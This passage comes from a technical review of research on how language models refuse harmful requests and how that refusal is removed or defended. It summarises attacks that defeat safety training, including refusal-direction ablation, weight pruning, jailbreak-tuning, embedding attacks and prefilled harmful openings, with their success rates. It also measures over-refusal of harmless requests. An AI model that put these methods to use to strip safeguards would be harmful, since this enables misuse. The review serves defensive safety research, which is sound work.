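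The probe worked much better on the header than on the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues trained it on harmful and harmless conversations, taking readings every 25 tokens. As the answer got longer, the two groups became easier to separate at the inserted header but harder to separate at the answer's last token. Probes at the header reached over 99.5% accuracy in all the model families they tested. This is likely because the activation at the last token mostly serves to predict the next word of the answer, while at the header the model has to determine how to begin a reply.

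The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B as percentages. The first column covers four sets of harmful requests, and the second covers the harmless requests in XSTest.

| Defence | Refused after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Recovery training | 47.0 to 61.3 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0 to 99.2 | 20.6 |
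| Header, then a short continuation | 79.2 to 93.6 | 6.2 |
| Header, then a probe | 99.7 to 100 | 0.4 |

The 0.4% counts only what the probe flagged, so users would presumably still see the 14% of refusals that come from the model itself. But the probe adds hardly any new mistakes, and it cut the average success rate of four jailbreak methods on this model from over 50% to 2%. One check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is.

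Zhang and colleagues describe the method as unlocking an innate sense of harm. The probe alone is weak evidence for this, since the model may not use the information a probe can read. Rethinking is stronger evidence, since the model writes the refusal itself without further training. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe still caught nearly all the harmful answers, but inserting the header often failed to produce a refusal. This looks like another case of a model recognising harm without refusing.

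Some harmful text may reach the user before a check, and the method can't withdraw it. Like an output filter, the method works only if whoever runs the model performs the checks. The probe also needs access to activations, which some hosted services don't provide.

### Replacing the refusal opening with a written decision

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the start of a reply controls the rest and try to make better use of it. They address attacks spread over several turns of conversation, where each message looks innocent and the model tends to open agreeably by the time the harmful request arrives. Their model begins every reply with one line on what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a line containing only the decision to comply or refuse, before writing the rest of the reply.

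A decision in a fixed format is easy to check. The researchers built their training conversations from requests they already knew were harmful or harmless, so a simple rule could compare the model's decision with the right one. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward of 1 if its final decision was correct and a reply followed it, and 0 otherwise. If the reply had not been required, the model could have scored well on harmful conversations by writing "refuse" and stopping.

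Results are in per cent. The average covers five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the next column gives results for the hardest set, which people wrote by hand. XSTest and XSB measure over-refusal.

| Model | Safe replies, average | Safe replies, human-written attacks | Over-refusal, XSTest / XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 / 30.0 |
| With the instructions only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 / 33.8 |
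| With training | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 / 54.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 / 15.6 |
| With the instructions only | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 / 37.9 |
| With training | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 / 56.8 |

Most of the gain in Llama came from training rather than the format, while in Qwen the instructions alone produced about half of the gain. Ma and colleagues describe over-refusal as "somewhat higher", which understates the increase. Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, and Qwen's rate more than tripled. The best competing method on Llama, trained on the same data, reached 86.3% safe replies with about as much over-refusal.

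To find out whether the written decision controls the reply, the researchers overwrote it in 104 test conversations. When they changed the decision to "refuse", even the models without training gave only safe replies. When they changed it to "comply", those models became much less safe, but the trained ones stayed mostly safe. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decisions. Leaving out the decision line during training did far more damage than leaving out the assessment, and on the human-written attacks it made Llama less safe than the original model.

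They also report that training changed the model's predictions most around the decision, using the same divergence measure as Qi and colleagues. This is weaker evidence than the forced decisions, which test the claim directly. They computed the divergence on replies from the original model, which contain no assessment or decision, so the divergence only peaks at about the position where a decision would normally be.

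The protection is still fairly shallow. When Ma and colleagues forced a refusal and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply, the models without training lost most of their safety after a handful of tokens. The trained Llama model lost its safety gradually, but the trained Qwen model did little better than its untrained version. Ma and colleagues consider this attack out of scope because their defence assumes that the attacker controls only the user's messages. They used fixed, pre-written attacks, so the results don't cover attackers who adjust the conversation to the model's stated decisions.

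### When a reasoning model decides

In a model that reasons in writing before it answers, refusal could form at the end of the request, during the reasoning, or when the answer begins. Weng and colleagues took readings from six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at the start of the reasoning, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through it, and just before the answer. Probes could detect harm at every point, though less well in the middle.

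The push towards refusal, by contrast, stayed weak throughout the reasoning and then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the answer. This figure is the harm-specific refusal writing score from the previous section, summed over the MLPs of all layers. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.94, so the jump doesn't require the models to reason first. The jump also appeared with all four lists of refusal words that the researchers tried on two of the models.

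The score measures how strongly a component favours particular words as the next token. In the middle of a line of reasoning, the next token is rarely the start of "I can't help", even when the model will go on to refuse. A low score there therefore doesn't rule out that refusal is already determined.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how far a model's reasoning settles whether it refuses. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, had each model reason about each request five separate times, and sampled five answers from each line of reasoning. They scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If one line of reasoning always leads to 0 and another always leads to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each line of reasoning, which means that the reasoning settled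 the outcome.

In all four models, the scores varied much less once the reasoning was fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the reasoning had determined the score almost completely before the answer began. Qwen3-8B, which showed the same reduction, is also one of the models in which Weng and colleagues saw the jump. A reasoning model therefore seems to write its refusal at the start of the answer, after its reasoning has largely determined whether it will refuse.

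Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests per model for which refusal or compliance depended on the line of reasoning. To see how early the outcome was settled, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained on text written by that larger model, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. One first sentence could lead to consistent refusal while another with nearly the same meaning led to consistent compliance. These sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from the same source. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. Its developer had trained it to reason about safety rules, whereas no such training is documented for the distilled models. That may explain the difference, though the models differ in many other ways.

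The distilled models are therefore also shallowly aligned, but the tokens that decide whether they refuse come at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. Ablating a refusal direction made all four reasoning models more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30%.

### A drop in the refusal signal at the end of reasoning

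Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, report what looks like the opposite of the jump before the answer. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off at about the same level as in safer models, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens. Those tokens are the fixed template that closes the reasoning.

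The two results concern different models. Yin and colleagues found that the score dropped little or not at all in models that refuse reliably, including Qwen3-Thinking, and rose towards the end in some of them. Weng and colleagues studied only Qwen models from the Qwen3 generation and the next. Both results fit the idea that the last step before the answer turns recognised harm into refusal in some models but not in others.

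The probes also measure different things. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, so it could tell the two apart just by detecting harm. This would explain why Yamaguchi and colleagues saw the outcome settled early in the distilled Llama model, while the refusal score from Yin and colleagues' probe stays high in such models until the reasoning ends. If the high score mostly reflects recognition of harm, the model may have been going to comply all along. The studies also used different requests, which could account for some of the difference between their findings.

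Yin and colleagues trace the drop to a small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, that suppress refusal at the closing template. Switching off about 3% of heads brought attack success below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, so something in the reasoning appears to contribute to the drop.

They used the drop to choose training data as well. For each harmful request, they took the difference between the average refusal score on the plateau and the score at the end:

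$$m = \big|\, \bar{s}_{\text{plateau}} - s_{\text{final}} \,\big|$$

A request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 has a difference of 0.7. Safety training on only the requests with the largest differences worked about as well as training on the full set, and brought attack success on plain harmful requests below 5%. The selected requests made up 1.7% of the data according to the paper's abstract and 1.3% according to its introduction. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so a rise in the refusal signal at the end ranks as high as a fall of the same size. This matters little in models where nearly all the changes are falls, but in a model where the signal rises on some requests and falls on others, the formula could select requests that the model already refuses.

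## How training writes refusal into the weights, and how later training removes it

Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, which may also explain why so much of refusal lies along one direction in the model's activations. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets traces a training step from the opening word of a refusal back to the activations that produce it, using OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with published versions from several stages of training.

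### Why repeated openings produce one direction

Each token $k$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_k$, and the model scores the token by multiplying this vector with the final activation. Supervised training on a refusal that opens with token $r$ minimises $-\log p(r)$. The change in the final activation that lowers this loss fastest is proportional to

$$w_r - \sum_k p(k)\, w_k$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to token $k$. Suppose the model expects "Sure" with probability 0.9 and "I" with probability 0.1, and the training example opens with "I". The change is then $w_{\text{I}} - 0.9\,w_{\text{Sure}} - 0.1\,w_{\text{I}} = 0.9\,(w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}})$, a push towards "I" and away from "Sure". If the model had expected "Here" instead, the push would be away from "Here" but still towards "I". When every refusal in the training set opens with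 "I", all the examples share that part of the push, whatever kind of harm they involve.

Stable rank measures how concentrated such pushes are. For a matrix $M$ with one row per example, it is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The numerator of the stable rank is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The denominator is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction, so a stable rank of 1 means that the whole sum lies along one direction. For example, ten refusals can be written as ten rows, each with a 1 in the column for the refusal's opening word and 0 elsewhere. If all ten open with "I", the stable rank is 10/10, or 1. If five open with "I", three with "Sorry" and two with "This", it is 10/5, or 2. If five different openings are used twice each, it is 10/2, or 5.

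Training moves activations only indirectly, by changing weights, so the actual movement can differ from this calculation. Labunets measured the actual movement by taking one tiny training step on each harmful prompt, recording how the activation moved, and then restoring the weights. In a middle layer, steps on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. Across 60 prompts, both these movements and the model's existing refusal signals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

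The main axis of the movements only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56. In the middle layer, the other directions seemed to depend more on the set of prompts than on whether the model was learning to refuse.

The published versions of OLMo show when the refusal direction appears. Ablating it made almost no difference in the base model, which seldom refused anyway. Ablation removed some refusals after supervised fine-tuning and considerably more after the later stages of preference and reinforcement learning. The direction changed little over those stages. The model may have come to depend on it more, but the stages also differed in data and training length, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

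If repeated openings concentrate refusal, varied openings should spread it out. Labunets tested this by training OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it normally answered. Each model's training refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, used equally often, and he compared the models once each refused about 60% of the questions. With more openings, the refusal signal had a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference-in-means direction removed fewer refusals. He computed each direction from the same questions he tested it on, which favours the attacker, so a badly estimated direction is unlikely to explain why ablation removed fewer refusals.

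Varying the openings of refusals takes a developer very little effort, but the evidence comes from one family of 1-billion-parameter models and small sets of English prompts. The tests also didn't include attacks that ablate several directions at once, which are the obvious next step when the signal is spread over several directions. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

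### How the training method changes the mechanism

The training method also affects where refusal ends up. Nguyen and colleagues tested their Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Some requests were direct, and others were disguised with simple tricks such as role play or encoded text. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
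|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5 | 72.1 | 33.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 | 31.0 | 7.4 |
| Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning | 6.7 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Preference optimisation | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Adding written reasoning to supervised fine-tuning cut Llama's rate on these prompts from 34.3% to 6.7%. It barely helped Llama against the adversarially worded prompts described at the start, so reasoning seems to help more with simple, familiar disguises than with subtler rewrites. Preference optimisation gave the lowest rates on both sets, but with the over-refusal described earlier.

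Nguyen and colleagues say they used the same training data for every method, but preference optimisation needs pairs of replies, so they gave it a different set. The fine-tuned models learned from 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The preference-trained models learned from 11,179 prompts, apparently all drawn from the safety data. Training only on safety examples could by itself make a model refuse more requests of every kind, so preference optimisation may be only partly responsible for the low attack rates and the over-refusal.

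The differences inside the models are harder to attribute to the data. In all three families, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimisation resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning-augmented fine-tuning. Ordinary and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning used the same prompts, so the added reasoning probably made the difference. It may have done so simply by changing what the model writes first. After reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, Gemma and Qwen began their replies with a block of reasoning, so their first token was no longer the start of a refusal.

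Activation patching also gave different results for each combination of method and model. The team patched only the most influential layers, which were late in the network, so the next table doesn't cover the components in earlier layers that detect harm.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The strongest attention head works against refusal | Many components contribute similar amounts | Late MLPs promote refusal |
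| Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning | One late MLP dominates | Two MLPs stand out, one for refusal and one against | A late MLP works strongly against refusal |
| Preference optimisation | Spread over several MLPs | Many components contribute similar amounts | Late MLPs promote refusal |

The same Llama head worked against refusal under all three methods, with an effect of −0.33 after ordinary fine-tuning, −0.20 after reasoning-augmented training and −0.15 after preference optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama is easier to fool after ordinary fine-tuning because its refusals are concentrated in attention heads. But the main head opposes refusal, so its weaker effect under the other two methods explains their better results more directly. Gemma was also vulnerable to role play after ordinary fine-tuning, although its refusals were spread evenly, so concentration can't be the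 whole explanation.

### Three goals that no method met together

Nguyen and colleagues argue that good safety training should spread refusal over many components, let developers strengthen it without damaging other abilities, and let them correct mistakes with small, local edits. None of the models met all three goals.

Llama failed on the second. Adding the refusal direction at moderate strength cut accuracy on 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions from 35.5% to 0% in the version trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and from 28.5% to 0% in the version trained with preference optimisation. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so neither version was far above chance before steering, but a score of zero means they had stopped giving usable answers. The same kind of steering barely changed Gemma's accuracy.

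The preference-trained Gemma model spread refusal most evenly but refused too many harmless requests. Steering whole layers away from refusal cut its over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a marginal rise in successful attacks. Steering a single attention head made over-refusal worse. The first and third goals conflict almost by definition, because changing one component can't have much effect when refusal depends on dozens of them. An easy local correction would also help an attacker. Failing to meet all three goals is therefore weaker evidence against these training methods than it might seem, and a developer may reasonably prefer robustness to ease of repair.

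The reasoning-trained Gemma model was the easiest to correct. Steering it towards refusal in the layers where the refusal direction was largest lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Steering in the layers that patching had identified as most influential lowered it by only 5.8 points. This fits the finding by Hase and colleagues that where a behaviour is located may be a poor place to edit it.

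### How little training it takes to remove refusal

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a finished chat model to specialise it, and this can remove refusal even when nobody intends it to. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that training Llama 2 7B on ten harmless instructions raised the attack success rate from about zero to 53%. With 100 instructions, it reached 94%. The paper counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some of these replies may have been harmless. Ordinary training examples nearly always begin by answering the request, which probably makes the model more likely to begin that way for harmful requests too.

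To see why refusal is so fragile, the team looked for the weights it depends on. They scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$I(W_{ij}) = \big|\,W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}\,\big|$$

which estimates how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a set of refusals would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. They scored the weights again on ordinary instructions, then kept those that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary replies.

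Removing this set, under 3% of the weights, raised attack success above 90%. The team also divided each weight matrix into ranks, simple pieces that each write along one direction. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks had a similar effect. In one such case, the model answered 71% of plain harmful requests while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed at 58%.

Refusal is harder to separate from ordinary ability than these small percentages suggest. When the researchers removed the weights that scored highest for refusal, without sparing those needed for ordinary replies, the model's general ability collapsed, with accuracy falling from 58% to about 35%. For the 3% result, they required only that accuracy stay above 50%, which allows a loss of up to 8 points, about a third of the earlier fall.

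### Freezing the weights that carry refusal

An obvious defence is to freeze the weights that matter for refusal and let later training change only the rest. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights that scored highest for refusal and training the model on the harmless instructions. The frozen shares appear to be shares of the whole model's weights. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

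| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights gave some protection against training on ten examples but almost none against training on 50. Even with two thirds of the weights frozen, training on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals, and someone who wanted to remove them could choose more effective data.

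Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. Suppose a frozen weight multiplies a harm signal by 2, and the model refuses when the result exceeds 4. A harmful request with a signal of 3 scores 6, so the model refuses it. Later training changes another weight on the same signal from 0 to −1. The score falls to $6 - 3 = 3$ and the model answers, even though the frozen weight has not changed. Wei and colleagues did not look for such pathways inside the fine-tuned models, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. They also froze only individual weights, not ranks.

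### Harmful and useful training change the same directions

Another kind of defence lets all the weights change but filters the change. Take the difference between an aligned model and its base model, $\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, and find the directions in weight space along which it is largest. If these directions carry safety, a developer could let later training proceed and then delete whatever part of the update interferes with them:

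$$\Delta_{\text{kept}} = (I - P_k)\,\Delta_{\text{later}}$$

Here $P_k$ projects onto the $k$ largest directions of $\Delta_A$. The arithmetic is the same as in ablation, applied to a change in the weights instead of an activation.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption behind this defence on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. Both updates overlapped with the alignment directions about as much as with random ones. But when the researchers kept only the part of an update within the alignment directions, more of the gain in mathematics or harmfulness survived than when they kept only the part within random directions. Any training seems to have a large effect along the alignment directions.

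The researchers then mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, making up 20% of the total, and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting update. On Qwen2.5 3B, this training raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and the average harm score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. As they removed more of the update, the two increases shrank together. Removing the alignment directions lowered mathematics accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harm at about the same rate. The rise in harm was small, which makes a selective effect harder to detect, but the pattern was similar in the other models. It also held when the researchers filtered single layers and when they used a model that had learned safety through preference optimisation.

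Perhaps safety has its own directions somewhere else in weight space. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates using

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

where $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the $k_V$ and $k_W$ main directions of the two updates. The result is 0 for updates at right angles and 1 when one update's main directions all lie within the other's. It has to be compared with chance. Two planes that meet at right angles in three-dimensional space share one line and score 0.5, but two random planes would score 0.67 on average.

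All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If safety had its own directions, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the safety update, since adding and removing safety would both change those directions. The researchers had produced the harmful and mathematics updates by briefly fine-tuning the same aligned model, which might explain some of their similarity. It can't explain why, in models the researchers had safety-trained themselves, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

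Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to activations, where it is less convincing. They compared the main directions of variation for harmful and mathematical prompts, found that these overlapped, and concluded that safety is not linearly separable in language models. But two groups of points can lie along the same line and still be far apart on it. Linear probes separate harmful from harmless requests, and ablating one direction suppresses refusal. They also measured activations at the last token the model generated, whereas most work on the refusal direction uses the tokens just before the reply.

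### Why both results count against weight-based defences

Wei and colleagues found weights specific to safety and Ponkshe and colleagues found none, because the two teams asked different questions. Wei and colleagues asked which weights a finished model needs in order to refuse, and deliberately excluded those that also serve ordinary replies. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the largest changes made by safety training are specific to safety, and excluded nothing. Where the methods are most similar, the results agree, because the weights that score highest for refusal also matter for general ability.

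A small set of weights can therefore be necessary for refusal without determining whether refusal survives later training. Freezing the set doesn't stop other weights from overriding it. With projection, a filter broad enough to remove the harmful part of an update also removes much of what the user wanted the model to learn. These experiments rule out only the simple choices, so someone might still find a better set of directions, for instance by leaving out those that useful training relies on, as Wei's team did with individual weights.

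Limiting changes to the model's behaviour seems more promising than limiting changes to particular weights. Qi and colleagues took the first approach with a loss designed to protect the first few tokens, and it blocked most of the damage even when the training data was harmful. Nobody has compared these approaches on the same model and data, and all of them depend on the developer controlling the later training.

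### When the attacker holds the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can ignore any rule about how to fine-tune it, so the only protection left is what the developer built into the weights before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences. Some train the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that it keeps refusing after a real one, and others disrupt the internal representations that harmful answers depend on.

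*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues that compared developers' claims for these defences with independent tests. Developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in independent tests the best defences withstood only several hundred.

*TamperBench* applies the same attacks and measurements to every model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, training on harmful data and direct changes to the activations. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging one that cut the model's score on a broad knowledge test by no more than 10%. A grader rated replies to harmful requests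 from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were.

Every model, with or without a defence, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that have jailbreak-like features. Keeping the best of many attempts inflates these scores slightly, but it is a realistic test of an open model, because an attacker can try as often as they like on their own computer and only has to succeed once. Ordinary post-training did not reliably help either. Base and post-trained models seemed to differ in how well they resisted tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

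Without the limit on lost knowledge, some tampered models looked more harmful but had lost so much ability that their answers might have been of little practical use. A defence that made a model lose its abilities under tampering would therefore count as a success, because the attacker would have a model that complies but can't help. A worst-case score also doesn't measure how much effort an attack took. A defence that fails against one attack in nine may still stop people who try only the simplest attacks, at least until someone uploads a tampered copy.

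The remaining option is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. A developer can remove documents about, say, producing biological weapons from the pretraining data. Hossain and colleagues call such safeguards "ignorance-based" and contrast them with refusal, but did not focus on them in their tests. To get around these safeguards, an attacker has to teach the model the missing material, rather than just remove refusal and recover an ability the model already had. That takes access to the right documents and more training than changing the opening words of a reply.

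Filtering does not stop an attacker who has the missing documents from training the model on them or pasting them into a prompt. The developer also has to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and legitimate researchers lose the removed knowledge too. Filtering works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Writing a phishing email, for example, takes little more than fluent English and some understanding of people, which no developer could filter out of a useful model. An open model's only internal safeguard against such harms is still its refusal, and every model in *TamperBench* lost much of its refusal to at least one attack.

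## Training a model to refuse when one internal signal is lost

Many successful jailbreaks weaken the signal along the refusal direction. A developer can imitate this during training by removing the direction from the model's activations and training the model to refuse anyway. The model then has to develop another way to refuse.

This is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model against attacks on itself. Yu and colleagues write the goal as

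$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \min_{\delta} \; z_\theta(H_x + \delta) \Big]$$

Here $H_x$ is the activations on a harmful request $x$, $\delta$ is a change to them, and $z_\theta$ measures how strongly a model with weights $\theta$ favours a refusal over a harmful answer. The minimum corresponds to the most damaging change within some limit, and training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that change. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the change. For instance, attention head dropout switches off random heads, while most of the methods below alter the residual stream directly.

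### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt harmful answers instead of strengthening refusal. Their method changes the activations that a model needs to write such an answer, so that the answer breaks down even when an attack has got past the refusal. During training, they compare the model with a frozen copy of the original. If $h$ is an activation in the original and $h'$ is the matching activation in the model being trained, the loss is

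$$L = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{harmful}}, h'_{\text{harmful}})\big) + c_r \,\|h_{\text{harmless}} - h'_{\text{harmless}}\|_2$$

The first term falls to zero once the activations for harmful answers are at right angles to the original ones. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they normally process, and the model often writes nonsense. The second term penalises any change in the activations for ordinary conversations.

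Across nine attacks and plain harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B. Refusals of everyday requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and from 2.2% to 6.2%, respectively.

One of the nine attacks adjusts the numbers that represent the input tokens, which requires access to the weights. In the original test, it succeeded on 15.7% of requests in the defended Mistral model and 9.6% in the defended Llama model. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) improved this attack and reached 100% on both. Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, and they consider the attack unrealistic against closed models. Their result therefore provides little evidence about ordinary jailbreaks, but it shows that the original test was too weak to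 support the claim based on it.

Latent adversarial training (LAT), also from 2024, is closer to the formula above. It uses gradients to search for the change to the residual stream that makes a harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to refuse under that change. Because of this search, each weight update takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the model, by Yu and colleagues' count, compared with one of each in ordinary fine-tuning.

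LAT protects well against many prompts but can leave refusal dependent on one direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that ablating the refusal direction in a version of Llama 3 8B trained with LAT produced harmful answers 91% of the time. Using different requests and judges, Coalson and Hong measured 51.5%, and Yu and colleagues measured 45%.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) suggests a reason. It found that latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrated refusal in Llama 2 7B more than ordinary safety training or adversarial training on the input. The LAT model was better at resisting attacks that used directions computed from other models, but more vulnerable to an attack that used a direction computed from its own activations. Adversarial training can therefore strengthen refusal without giving the model another signal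 to rely on if one is lost.

### Removing the refusal direction during training

Yu and colleagues propose refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which replaces the compute-intensive search for the worst possible change with ablation of the refusal direction. To justify this, they compared the direction with 99 random changes of the same size. Directions from the last few layers reduced the preference for refusal more than nearly all the random ones. They conclude that ablation approximates the worst possible change, but the test doesn't support a claim that strong, because 99 random vectors cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions.

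Every four training steps, ReFAT takes 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and computes a new difference-in-means direction for each layer, since training shifts the old ones. With probability $p$, it removes these directions while the model processes a harmful request, and it trains the model to produce a refusal either way. On harmless requests, it leaves the activations alone and trains the model to give a helpful answer. With $\tilde{H}_x$ for the ablated activations, the loss is

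$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\,p \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \tilde{H}_x) + (1-p)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H_x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H_x)\big]$$

After training, the model runs normally, with no ablation.

The researchers set the projection to zero during training, although they set it to the average for harmless requests when they attack a model. Calculating the average slowed training and brought little benefit. Using zero makes the simulated damage less realistic for Llama 3. Yu and colleagues found that the model's projections for harmless requests are well away from zero, so setting the projection to zero doesn't necessarily stop it from refusing.

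The researchers tested ReFAT with 400 harmful requests and the four kinds of jailbreak from their earlier analysis: automatically found suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates. Each cell in the table gives the average success rate of these four attacks, then the success rate of ablating the refusal direction, both in per cent. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses gradients to find damaging changes to the input rather than to the residual stream.

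| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.6 / 53.3 | 70.9 / 85.6 | 34.8 / 92.8 |
| Refusal training on the same data | 16.5 / 50.8 | 41.6 / 70.0 | 26.5 / 44.2 |
| CAT | 9.2 / 36.5 | 27.0 / 67.2 | 12.0 / 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 7.8 / 10.4 | 18.4 / 21.1 | 9.2 / 18.8 |

Training on the same data without ablation barely improved Llama, so the ablation must account for the improvement there. In Mistral, the data alone produced more than half of the gain. On Llama, ReFAT did better than LAT against PAIR (11.5% compared with 20.7%) but worse against suffixes (13.3% compared with 9.1%).

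ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update. R2D2, another method in the comparison, runs a suffix attack on the model throughout training and needs 2,566 forward passes. ReFAT's side effects were small. Compliance with harmless requests from XSTest rose from 97.2% to 97.6% in Llama, but fell from 92.4% to 88.4% in Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% in Gemma.

When the researchers ablated the refusal direction, the original Llama model opened with a friendly remark about the request and then answered it, while the trained model opened in much the same tone but then declined. A developer would want this change if refusal normally depends too heavily on a reply's opening words, although the paper shows only a few such replies.

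Some suffixes still worked, often by pushing the model into Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions and suggest using more varied ones.

### Adding random damage and harmful openings

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yuanbo Xie and colleagues combine ablation with training on answers that have already started badly. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. For every layer $l$, it makes a random choice $Q_l$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It makes another such choice, $M_{l,t}$, for every token $t$ in that layer, and removes the direction only where both are 1:

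$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top h_t^{(l)})$$

With $p = 0.5$, each token loses the direction at about a quarter of the layers. The pattern of removal varies between examples, so the model can't learn a refusal that works under only one pattern. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to continue with a refusal, as in the recovery training that Qi and colleagues developed.

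The value of $p$ controls a trade-off between robustness and over-refusal. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in per cent.

| Probability $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after ablating the refusal direction | 77.7 | 79.7 | 73.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answers under CodeAttack | 46.7 | 14.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 40.5 | 49.5 |

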